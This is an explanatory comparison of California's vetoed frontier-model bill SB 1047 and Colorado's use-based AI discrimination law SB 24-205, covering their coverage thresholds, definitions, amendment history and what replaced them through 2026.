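# Regulating frontier models or consequential decisions: California's SB 1047 and Colorado's SB 24-205

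## The two bills and what became of them

In 2024, the legislatures of California and Colorado each passed a bill on artificial intelligence. California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed safety duties on companies that train the largest and most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Colorado's SB 24-205, titled Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence, placed duties on companies that build or use AI for decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It became law, but the legislature replaced it in May 2026, before any company had to comply with it. Both states have enacted other laws on the same subjects, but the 2024 texts are still useful to compare because their drafters gave nearly opposite answers to the question of whom an AI law should cover.

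### Models, systems and uses

Most AI products have layers, often owned by different companies. The bottom layer may be a language model, which takes in text and produces text in reply. An AI company trains a model by running an enormous quantity of text through a network of adjustable numbers and gradually changing the numbers until the output improves. The trained network is the model, and its numbers are called weights. The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines weights as parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how inputs become outputs. A language model of this kind is not limited to one task, and people can use it to draft letters, summarize contracts or write code.

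Suppose a software firm pays for access to the model and builds a hiring tool on it. The firm writes instructions for comparing a résumé with a job description, connects the model to a database of applications, converts the output into a score out of 100, and adds a screen where recruiters can sort the candidates. The whole product is a system, and the language model is only one component of it. The firm could swap in a rival company's model without most customers noticing. It could also leave out the language model and score résumés with a much smaller model it trained itself.

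A hotel company in Denver with 300 applicants for one manager's post might run every application through the tool and interview the ten people at the top of the list. That use of the system matters a good deal to the 290 applicants who aren't interviewed. If the company used the tool only to find applications with a missing page, much less would depend on the output, although the system and the model inside it would be the same.

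So a fact about one layer often determines very little about the next. The AI company fixed the amount of computing used to train the model before the software firm wrote any code, and neither of them decides how the hotel company uses the scores.

Legal texts do not always distinguish AI models from AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of definitions in laws and technical standards, found many well-developed definitions of an AI system, such as those in the European Union's AI Act and the standards of the International Organization for Standardization. It found few definitions of an AI model, and these were often derived from the definition of a system. The two state bills fit this pattern. Colorado's bill defines "artificial intelligence system" but not "model". SB 1047 was about models, but its list of definitions has no general entry for the word either. It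 defines "covered model", its term for a model large and costly enough to fall under the bill, and "artificial intelligence", which it describes as a kind of system.

### Two ways to decide who has duties

A law's coverage rule defines which models, systems or firms the law applies to. A company outside the rule can ignore the rest of the law, however strict it is. In the hiring example, a legislature could give duties to the AI company, the software firm, the hotel company, or some combination of them. The legislature's choice determines what information the responsible party has and which harms it can prevent.

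Model-based regulation attaches duties to a property of the AI model. The property that lawmakers have mostly reached for is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model. SB 1047 worked this way. It covered models above set thresholds of compute and training cost, and some of its duties began before training did, at a point when the model had no users at all. Lawyers at the firm Covington, writing on its blog Inside Global Tech in 2024, pointed out that the compute threshold mirrored one in the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, which tied testing and reporting requirements to it. Under a rule of this type the AI company in the example has duties if its model is big enough. The software firm and the hotel company have none, unless one of them puts the model through further training on a very large scale. (SB 1047 also had a smaller set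 of duties for operators of computing clusters, whose customers might rent enough capacity to train a covered model.)

Use-based regulation attaches duties to what an AI system is used for, whatever the size of its model. Colorado's 2024 law took this approach, and its main duties concerned "high-risk" systems, which are, in brief, those that make or substantially contribute to decisions on matters such as work, credit, housing, insurance or health care. Under the law, the software firm in the example is a "developer" and the hotel company a "deployer", and both would have had duties toward the 300 applicants. Those duties would have been the same whether the tool ran on one of the world's largest language models or on a small model the firm had trained on an office computer. The law also reached beyond high-risk systems by requiring a business that offered consumers any AI system meant to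 interact with them to make sure they knew it was AI.

A legislature can combine both approaches. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* notes that the EU's AI Act seeks to assign separate obligations to model providers and system providers. In 2024 California and Colorado each passed a bill that heavily favored one approach.

### Who wrote the bills, and against what

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. Its sponsors, which in California usually means outside groups that back a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Wiener's announcement of the bill's final passage, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, listed the dangers the bill was meant to address as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the development of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and "automated crime".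 The bill grouped these under the term "critical harm", which covered mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, and other harms of comparable severity. Most of these harms lay in the future, and the bill's findings refer to what "future development in artificial intelligence" might make possible without proper human control.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol that included testing for critical harm. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it would have needed a yearly audit by an outside firm. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, within 72 hours according to Inside Global Tech.

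Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the state senate majority leader, was the lead sponsor of Colorado's bill, and Representatives Brianna Titone and Manuel Rutinel sponsored it in the house. Rodriguez came to AI from consumer protection, having led the bill that became Colorado's consumer data privacy law in 2021. By 2024 he belonged to a task force of legislators from several states who hoped to pass similar AI laws. That spring, News From The States' *Colorado lawmakers consider landmark artificial intelligence regulations* quoted him as saying "This bill isn't trying to change the world right now" and telling a committee that it was about "accountability for biases and discrimination" and about people knowing when they are dealing with AI.

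Colorado's SB 24-205 addressed algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment or impact, based on a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability, that results from the use of an AI system. News From The States gave two examples, a hiring algorithm that favors men because it picks up on words more common in men's résumés and diagnostic software that is less accurate for Black patients because white patients are overrepresented in its data. When the state senate passed the bill, Colorado Senate Democrats wrote in *Senate Approves Rodriguez's Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence* that biased outcomes were already occurring in hiring, housing, finance and health coverage.

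Colorado's SB 24-205 likewise based its duties on the harm it aimed to prevent, which was algorithmic discrimination. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of such discrimination. A developer could support its claim that it had used reasonable care by giving its customers documentation about the system. A deployer could support the same claim by taking steps such as assessing the system's impact, notifying the people affected, letting them correct wrong data, and offering an appeal against an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

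The bills' aims partly explain their coverage rules. SB 1047 addressed dangers such as a model helping someone attack a power grid. Nobody knows in advance who that person will be, so the company that trained the model is an obvious place to put a duty. SB 24-205 addressed harms such as the unfair ranking of job applicants, where the employer knows who applied and whom it rejected, but the company that trained the underlying model may know neither.

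### From 2024 to the end of 2026

Colorado acted first. Rodriguez introduced SB 24-205 on April 10, 2024, four weeks before the legislative session ended. The senate passed it 23–11 on May 3. The house passed it 41–22 on May 8, the last day of the session, and the senate accepted the house's changes the same day. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17 but told lawmakers he had reservations. In June, Michigan Public (2024) reported that plans to change the law were already under way. The official record lists the act as effective on the day of signing, but the duties on companies were not to start until February 1, 2026.

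California's assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, and the senate gave its final approval the next day, 29–9. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected, among other things, that the bill selected models by cost and scale without considering whether they were deployed in high-risk settings, but agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

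Exactly a year later, on September 29, 2025, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener: SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) presents the law as a response to a report by experts the governor had convened. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but it relies mainly on publication and reporting. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, for instance, and creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state.

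Colorado's legislature, meanwhile, delayed the start of the duties under the state's law from February to June 30, 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case against it. xAI, the Justice Department and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case. On April 27, 2026, a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

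A task force that Polis had convened, whose members included a consumer health advocate and the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, had already published a draft replacement in March. Rodriguez introduced a nearly identical bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, and the senate passed it 34–1 and the house 57–6. Polis signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the duties in SB 24-205 were due to begin.

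Woodruff (2026), in *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, reported that Rodriguez complained to a committee about how much technology companies had spent to influence the outcome. Rodriguez sponsored the replacement bill but said, "It's not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that." The senator also described it as a response to the Trump administration's different direction on regulating AI. Supporters on the task force called the bill a compromise in which every side had given something up.

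The new law is still use-based. It replaces the term "high-risk AI system" with "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), and its duties center on telling people when ADMT has materially influenced an important decision about them. These duties are due to start on January 1, 2027. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could still delay them. The attorney general's rules for applying the law were also unfinished in late October, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked that obligations under the rules start at least twelve months after the final version is published. The draft the Chamber was responding to kept the January date, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

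That date had not changed by November 20, when *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compared the new Colorado law with California regulations on automated decision-making technology. The regulations come from California's consumer privacy law, not from SB 1047 or SB 53, and apply to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing and hiring. They take effect on the same day as Colorado's new duties, so from January 2027 California is due to have rules on both frontier models and consequential decisions.

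## How SB 1047 selected models by computing power and cost

Nearly every duty in SB 1047 depended on the definition of "covered model" in section 22602. In the text that the California Legislature sent to Newsom, a newly trained model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that amount of computing cost more than $100 million. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A new model that met only one of these conditions was not covered.

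### Counting operations and pricing them

Developers had to calculate the $100 million using the average market price of cloud compute (chips rented in someone else's data center) at the start of training, so the figure could differ a lot from what they paid. A company with its own data centers or a large discount would have used the same prices as everyone else. Salaries and the cost of data did not count. The bill required only that the developer's own assessment be reasonable.

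The definition had no rule on whether to include, for example, failed training runs or the computing a company uses to generate training data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047* (August 2024), interpreted the $100 million as including the developer's own fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on additional data.

Take a language model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) that a company trains on 40 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For this model, that gives

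6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the compute threshold.

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The training run then takes 3 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 83 million chip-hours, which is nearly 35,000 chips running for 100 days. At an average market price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $167 million and the model is covered. At $1, the run costs $83 million and a model with the same parameters and abilities is not covered.

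The table below repeats the calculation at four prices. The third column gives the training compute at which a model reaches both thresholds.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of the example model | Compute at which coverage begins | Example model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $167 million | 1.00 × 10^26 | Yes |
| $1.44 | $120 million | 1.00 × 10^26 | Yes |
| $1.00 | $83 million | 1.44 × 10^26 | No |
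| $0.50 | $42 million | 2.88 × 10^26 | No |

At $1.44 the two thresholds coincide, because 10^26 operations then cost almost exactly $100 million. They roughly coincided while the legislature was debating the bill. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), commenting on the July text, put the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at about $100 million.

When chips cost less than $1.44 an hour, any model that passes the cost threshold also passes the compute threshold, so the 10^26 figure no longer affects which models are covered. Faster chips at the same hourly price have the same effect. thezvi was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, and so expected the cost threshold to decide which models were covered. From 2026, the bill would also have raised that threshold each year in line with California's consumer price index.

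The cost threshold meant that as computing got cheaper, the bill would still cover the most expensive models but would stop covering models that had once been at the frontier. According to lawyers at Inside Global Tech, the threshold was meant to exclude models developed by small companies. It does that well, because a startup that spent $20 million training its own model from scratch would be outside the bill however much computing the money bought. But if a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations was dangerous enough to need testing when computing cost $2 an hour, it is hard to see why it would need less testing at $1, when more people could afford to train one.

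### Fine-tuned models and other copies

Under the enrolled bill, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model created a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million at average market prices. The company then became a developer with its own duties. For the 500-billion-parameter model above, 3 × 10^25 operations means training on another 10 trillion tokens, a quarter of the original amount. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $42 million. Few businesses that adapt a model to their own needs fine-tune it on that scale.

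The bill addressed smaller changes with the term "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies changed without fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. The category was meant to keep the original developer responsible for what it had released. The developer had to consider the risks from derivatives as well as from the model itself, and making a derivative did not by itself make someone a developer.

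The clause on fine-tuned copies, 22602(f)(3), doesn't quite work as written. Read literally, it treats a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning uses no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. For the example model at $2 per chip-hour, that means fine-tuning on more than 2.4 trillion tokens but no more than 10 trillion. A copy trained for $500 to ignore the model's safeguards would be neither a new covered model nor, under this clause, a derivative.

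This is almost certainly a drafting error. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the bill, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and adds that a person who fine-tunes with less than $10 million of compute "has no obligations under the bill". thezvi likewise read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for cheap fine-tunes. The June version of the clause had no dollar figure. In August, Wiener added a permanent $10 million floor for fine-tuning. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from the campaign for the bill, presented this floor as protection for the open-source community. The drafters seem to have put the same words about cost into both definitions. Those words protect people who fine-tune cheaply when used to define a covered model, but using them to define a derivative excludes those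 people's models from the category meant to include them.

A court might well have corrected this error, since the bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The error also mattered less than it might seem, because developers had to explain in their safety protocols how their tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards.

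Fine-tuning posed a more basic difficulty that even perfect drafting would not have removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, pointed out that the original developer would have to answer for a model's safety under additional training of up to nearly a third of the compute threshold. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. It cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's own guidance indicated that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or around 200,000 tokens. For the 500-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens takes 6 × 10^17 operations, which one chip can perform in 25 minutes for less than a dollar.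 Responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner only at fifty million times that amount of compute.

### Who could move the thresholds

The enrolled bill would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the part of the definition that set compute thresholds for initial training and fine-tuning, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The regulations had to target models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. The agency also had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as likely to cause such harm, similar thresholds in federal rules, and comments from industry, academics and the open-source community. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. If the agency adopted none, the original thresholds stayed in force.

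The agency could not change the $100 million or $10 million cost thresholds. When the Assembly committee defended the bill as "not onerous", it emphasized that only the legislature could alter the cost threshold for initial training.

The restriction made it easier for the agency to exempt models than to cover more of them. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons why the compute threshold might need to change. Models with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and testing them would make little sense once models a thousand times larger existed. Or better data and designs might make a model with 10^25 operations dangerous. The agency could have exempted the harmless models by raising the compute threshold. Lowering it to 10^25 would have had no effect, because at $2 per chip-hour a model of that size costs about $14 million to train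 and would still have fallen below the cost threshold. Such a model would have been covered only if the price exceeded $14 per chip-hour. thezvi also wrote that the agency could raise the thresholds but could not in practice lower them.

The committee recognized part of the problem. It acknowledged that the legislature might have to step in if the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of causing critical harm. The drafters in effect guaranteed small developers that no agency could extend the bill to cover them, and accepted that it might miss dangerous models until lawmakers acted again.

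### What a covered model's developer had to do, and when

The first duties applied before initial training began, so a developer had to work out beforehand whether the planned run would cross both thresholds. If it would, the developer needed security protections, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place before training. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure and say when the company would carry out a full shutdown, and it had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted version and let the attorney general see the full version on request. The shutdown requirement applied only to training and to models and derivatives the developer controlled, so a company that had published its model's weights did not have to be able to switch off copies on other people's computers.

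The developer had to meet the next set of duties before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The duties would therefore have applied to a company that used an unreleased model internally to write its own software. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure that people could attribute the model's actions to that model. The bill banned releasing the model, or using it beyond those three purposes, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

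The developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of the model's first release or use. It had to repeat the statement every year while the model stayed in use. It also had to reassess its safeguards every year, in addition to the yearly outside audit. The 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents applied to events such as the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

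The bill gave operators of computing clusters separate, lighter duties. It covered clusters whose machines were linked by a data center network faster than 100 gigabits per second, could be used for AI training and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that capacity, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to collect the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. These rules would have given the state some way to learn of a large training run from someone other than the company doing the training.

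### How "critical harm" narrowed the duties

Most of the developer's duties were about critical harm and nothing else. The enrolled bill listed four kinds:

- mass casualties that result when someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for, if they cause mass casualties or $500 million or more of damage;
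- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it, and that results in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a public library. It also excluded harm from larger software to which the model had not materially contributed, and harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

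SB 1047's thresholds determined which models were covered, and its definition of critical harm limited what their developers had to look for. A covered model could therefore cause a great deal of other damage without triggering these duties. If the language model inside a hiring tool consistently marked down older applicants, its developer might have broken employment or other law, but SB 1047 did not require the developer to test for the problem.

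Earlier drafts covered the same four kinds of harm under the term "hazardous capability", and counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Assembly committee thought this test exempted too much. It gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the test with the narrower exemption for publicly accessible information. In August the drafters narrowed the definition by changing "enabled" to "materially enabled" and adding the exclusion for harm that the developer's own conduct did not bring about.

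### How the thresholds changed from February to August 2024

The number 10^26 was in the bill from the start, and matched the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, noted the match and also quoted Wiener's own case for the figure. The largest models to date were thought to have used only about 10^25 operations, Wiener argued, and tests suggested that they did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs. Average performance rises predictably with compute, though performance on any single task is harder to predict. A model beyond 10^26 would be larger than anything anyone had tested, so that was a sensible point at which to require a test. (How well compute predicts danger is a separate matter.)

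As introduced in February, the bill referred to models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", as the law firm Benesch noted at the time. Taken literally, that phrase could have limited the compute threshold to models trained that year. It was still in the bill in March, and the Senate committee recorded that Wiener had agreed to remove it from that clause.

The March text also had an alternative criterion for coverage, which did not depend on cost. It covered a model if the developer had used enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This was meant to keep up with progress in training methods. If developers learned to get the same performance from a fifth of the compute, the bill would still cover their models.

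A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that there was "little to no certainty" about what this meant in practice. It also argued that any threshold of this kind would be obsolete within a year, and that the definition equated size with risk even though a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The Senate Judiciary Committee agreed at least that the definition was unclear, because nobody had settled who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to work on the definition.

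By June 5 the bill no longer covered models based on benchmark performance, and it had added the $100 million condition. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* had earlier said that covered models "would cost over $100,000,000 to train", but it was describing a draft that still covered models with similar capabilities. Turning that description into a legal condition made the bill much easier to apply, because a developer can estimate a price more easily than it can predict the performance of a model it hasn't trained. It also meant that larger and larger models would be exempt as computing got cheaper, whereas the benchmark criterion would have covered smaller models as training methods improved.

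The Assembly committee's June amendments also let a state body update the compute thresholds, and they based the cost calculation on compute prices at the start of training, where the earlier wording had referred to the time of training. Previously, a fine-tuned model stopped counting as a derivative once the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original model's training compute. The amendments replaced that percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which was 30 percent of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations but 3 percent for one trained with 10^27.

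The same amendments closed two gaps in the rules on who was responsible. The old definition of "developer" covered anyone who created, owned or had responsibility for a model, but excluded computing clusters. The committee worried that a company might avoid the rules by buying a cluster and training its model there. The new definition covered whoever performed the initial training, or fine-tuning above the threshold. The old text also exempted derivatives from most of the bill's requirements without specifying that someone else had to own them. A developer could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and argued that the copy was exempt.

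The largest change removed a way for developers to avoid many of the bill's duties. In March, they could do so by making a "positive safety determination", a finding that they could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability. By June this had become the "limited duty exemption". Developers were supposed to decide whether a model qualified before they trained it, which the Chamber of Commerce called a catch-22, because a company can't test a model that doesn't exist. The committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing. Since the bill treated advanced models above a certain size as inherently risky, the committee also saw little sense in exempting some of them completely, so its amendments removed the exemption. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript. From then on, a developer whose model exceeded the two thresholds had to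 fulfill the duties, including the assessment, even if it could show that the model was harmless.

The August 15 amendments, many of them along lines Anthropic had suggested, added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. They also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and gave its power over the compute thresholds to the Government Operations Agency. Earlier drafts required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk, but the final bill required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. The amendments left the two main thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, as they had been in June.

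## How Colorado's 2024 law selected systems by the decisions they affect

Colorado's 2024 law had no thresholds for training compute or cost like SB 1047's 10^26 operations and $100 million. Whether a company had duties depended on a series of definitions in section 6-1-1701 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The definitions start with almost any AI system and narrow to the companies that build or use one to help decide things such as who gets a job.

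### From AI system to high-risk system

The law defined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition is not limited to any technique or minimum size. A formula with a dozen adjustable numbers that a lender fitted to its old loan records would probably qualify, and so would a frontier model. A program that only applies a rule someone wrote by hand, such as rejecting any form without a signature, arguably infers nothing and so falls outside the definition.

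The main duties applied only if the system affected a consequential decision. This meant a decision with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a consumer got something in one of eight areas, or on its cost or terms:

- education enrollment or opportunities;
- employment or employment opportunities;
- financial or lending services;
- essential government services;
- health-care services;
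- housing;
- insurance;
- legal services.

A consumer was any individual living in Colorado, so job applicants and patients counted. The definition of a consequential decision included cost and terms as well as refusals, so a lender that approved a loan at a higher interest rate had also made one if the difference was material. According to Byte Back (2024), a legal blog that followed the bill, lawmakers had cut criminal justice remedies and essential goods and services from the original list. The final law therefore probably would not have covered software that predicts reoffending for a parole board.

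A system could qualify by making the decision itself or by being a "substantial factor" in it. The second test was easy to meet, because the system's output only had to assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. The attorney general would not have had to prove that the output changed the result for any particular person. The law expressly included any AI-generated prediction, recommendation or other content about a consumer that someone used as a basis for the decision.

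The version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) that Rodriguez introduced in April was narrower than the final law. It required the output to be a "key factor" in a human's decision, and gave the example of a score that a reviewer uses as a "primary factor". The final law covered a recruiter who treated a score as one of six considerations, but the April version might not have.

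The low bar stayed controversial after the law passed. In December 2024 BSA, a software industry group, proposed that an output should count only if it "alters" the outcome, in a marked-up copy of the law titled *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The attorney general would then have had to show what the decision would have been without the AI. Rodriguez chaired an official task force on the law, the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which could not settle the matter. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists the definition of "substantial factor" among the issues on which stakeholders firmly disagreed. At the final hearing, some members wanted to expand the definitions and others to narrow them, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*.

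A high-risk AI system was any AI system that, "when deployed", made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. This definition was slightly circular, because the law defined "deploy" as using a high-risk system. But the law's definitions applied "unless the context otherwise requires", so a court would presumably have read "deployed" as "used". A deployer was anyone doing business in Colorado who used a high-risk system. A developer was anyone doing business there who built an AI system, or who deliberately changed one in a way that created a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination.

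No step in this chain depended on training compute, cost or company size, so a two-person startup could be a developer and a dentist with one receptionist could be a deployer. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), contrasted this with state privacy laws, which typically apply only to companies that handle a certain amount of data or reach a certain revenue.

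### A résumé-ranking tool, with one fact changed at a time

A hotel company in Denver might have 300 applicants for a manager's job and use a tool it bought to score each résumé out of 100. A recruiter would read the scores before choosing ten people to interview.

The tool is an AI system, because it infers a score from the text of a résumé. Choosing whom to interview is a decision about an employment opportunity, and it is surely material, since the hotel won't hire anyone it hasn't interviewed. The scores assist the recruiter and could change who gets an interview. The tool is therefore a high-risk system, even though a human has the last word. The hotel company is its deployer, and the software firm that built it is its developer. The law firm Loeb & Loeb explained "high-risk" with a similar example, AI that scans an applicant's résumé, in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).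 Applicants who live in other states are not "consumers", so if 60 of the 300 do, the hotel would have owed its notices and explanations only to the other 240.

If the tool still produces scores but the recruiter never opens them, the scores no longer assist in the decision, so the tool is not a high-risk system in this hotel's hands and the hotel is not a deployer. Another hotel that uses the same software and reads the scores is a deployer. The case would be harder to classify if the recruiter looked at the scores but later insisted on having given them no weight. The scores could have altered the outcome, but whether they assisted depends on what the recruiter was thinking. If the ten people who got interviews also had the ten highest scores, the attorney general would have had good reason to doubt the recruiter's account.

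If the tool only converts the 300 résumés to a single layout, the hotel can rely on the law's exclusion for systems intended to perform "a narrow procedural task". But if the tool also condenses each résumé to five lines and the recruiter reads nothing else, the recruiter is using AI-generated content about a consumer as a basis for the decision. The hotel could argue that summarizing is still a narrow procedural task, a phrase the law doesn't define. Its argument would have been stronger under the April bill, which also excluded systems that performed a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) left out that exclusion, and the enacted law doesn't contain it.

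Finally, suppose the software firm sold the tool for ranking suppliers' bids against a specification, and the hotel uses it to rank résumés against a job description instead. The tool is still high-risk, because the definition depends on what a system does when someone uses it. The April bill covered only systems that someone had "specifically developed and marketed", or intentionally and substantially modified, for consequential decisions. Under that bill, the hotel could have ranked its applicants with the unmodified tool and owed them none of the high-risk duties. The "when deployed" test, which appeared in the Judiciary Committee amendment, covered such uses. It also meant that a customer could turn a firm's product into a high-risk system without the firm's knowledge.

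### Exclusions for tasks and technologies

The law excluded systems intended for narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded systems intended to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns, as long as they weren't intended to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. An example of the second kind would be software that warns a company when a recruiter has started rejecting an unusually large number of older applicants.

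Both exclusions depended on what the system "is intended to" do, but the law did not specify whose intention counted. The exclusions also still applied if the system's output turned out to affect the decision. For example, a tool that only copies degrees and dates from résumés into a table might often fail to recognize foreign degrees, and a recruiter who sees a blank might reject the applicant. This could well be discrimination on the basis of national origin, but on a literal reading the tool stays excluded because its intended task is narrow and procedural.

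The law also excluded 18 listed technologies, including calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spell-checking, spam filters, firewalls, AI-enabled video games and anti-fraud technology that did not use facial recognition. A technology lost its exclusion if, in use, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. For example, a landlord who used an AI feature in a spreadsheet to predict which applicants would pay late, and chose tenants accordingly, could not have relied on the exclusion for spreadsheets.

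Logically, this list excluded nothing that the law would otherwise have covered. A spreadsheet that plays no part in a consequential decision is not a high-risk system, and one that does play a part loses the exclusion. Rice and colleagues acknowledged that critics might call the list redundant, but suggested that Rodriguez had probably included it for clarity and to win support, after California's privacy agency had faced complaints that its draft rules on automated decisions were too broad.

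The last item on the list was technology, such as chatbots, that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, make referrals or recommendations, and answer questions. A chatbot qualified only if an accepted use policy prohibited it from generating discriminatory or harmful content. Rice and colleagues thought this condition might encourage good conduct without direct regulation. The legal incentive was weak, though, because a chatbot that only told tenants where to park was not high-risk even without such a policy. And the law would have covered any chatbot that asked prospective tenants about their income and turned some of them away, whatever its policy.

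### Exempt companies and small deployers

Section 6-1-1705 exempted some systems and companies that met the definitions. A company that relied on an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

The law exempted high-risk systems that a federal agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had approved or cleared. This could have excluded diagnostic software that is less accurate for Black patients, an example News From The States had used to explain the bill. If the FDA had cleared the software, neither its maker nor the hospital using it would have had duties under the law. A system could also be exempt if it complied with federal standards at least substantially equivalent to Colorado's. Work under contracts with the Defense Department, the Commerce Department or NASA was exempt too, unless the system affected decisions about employment or housing.

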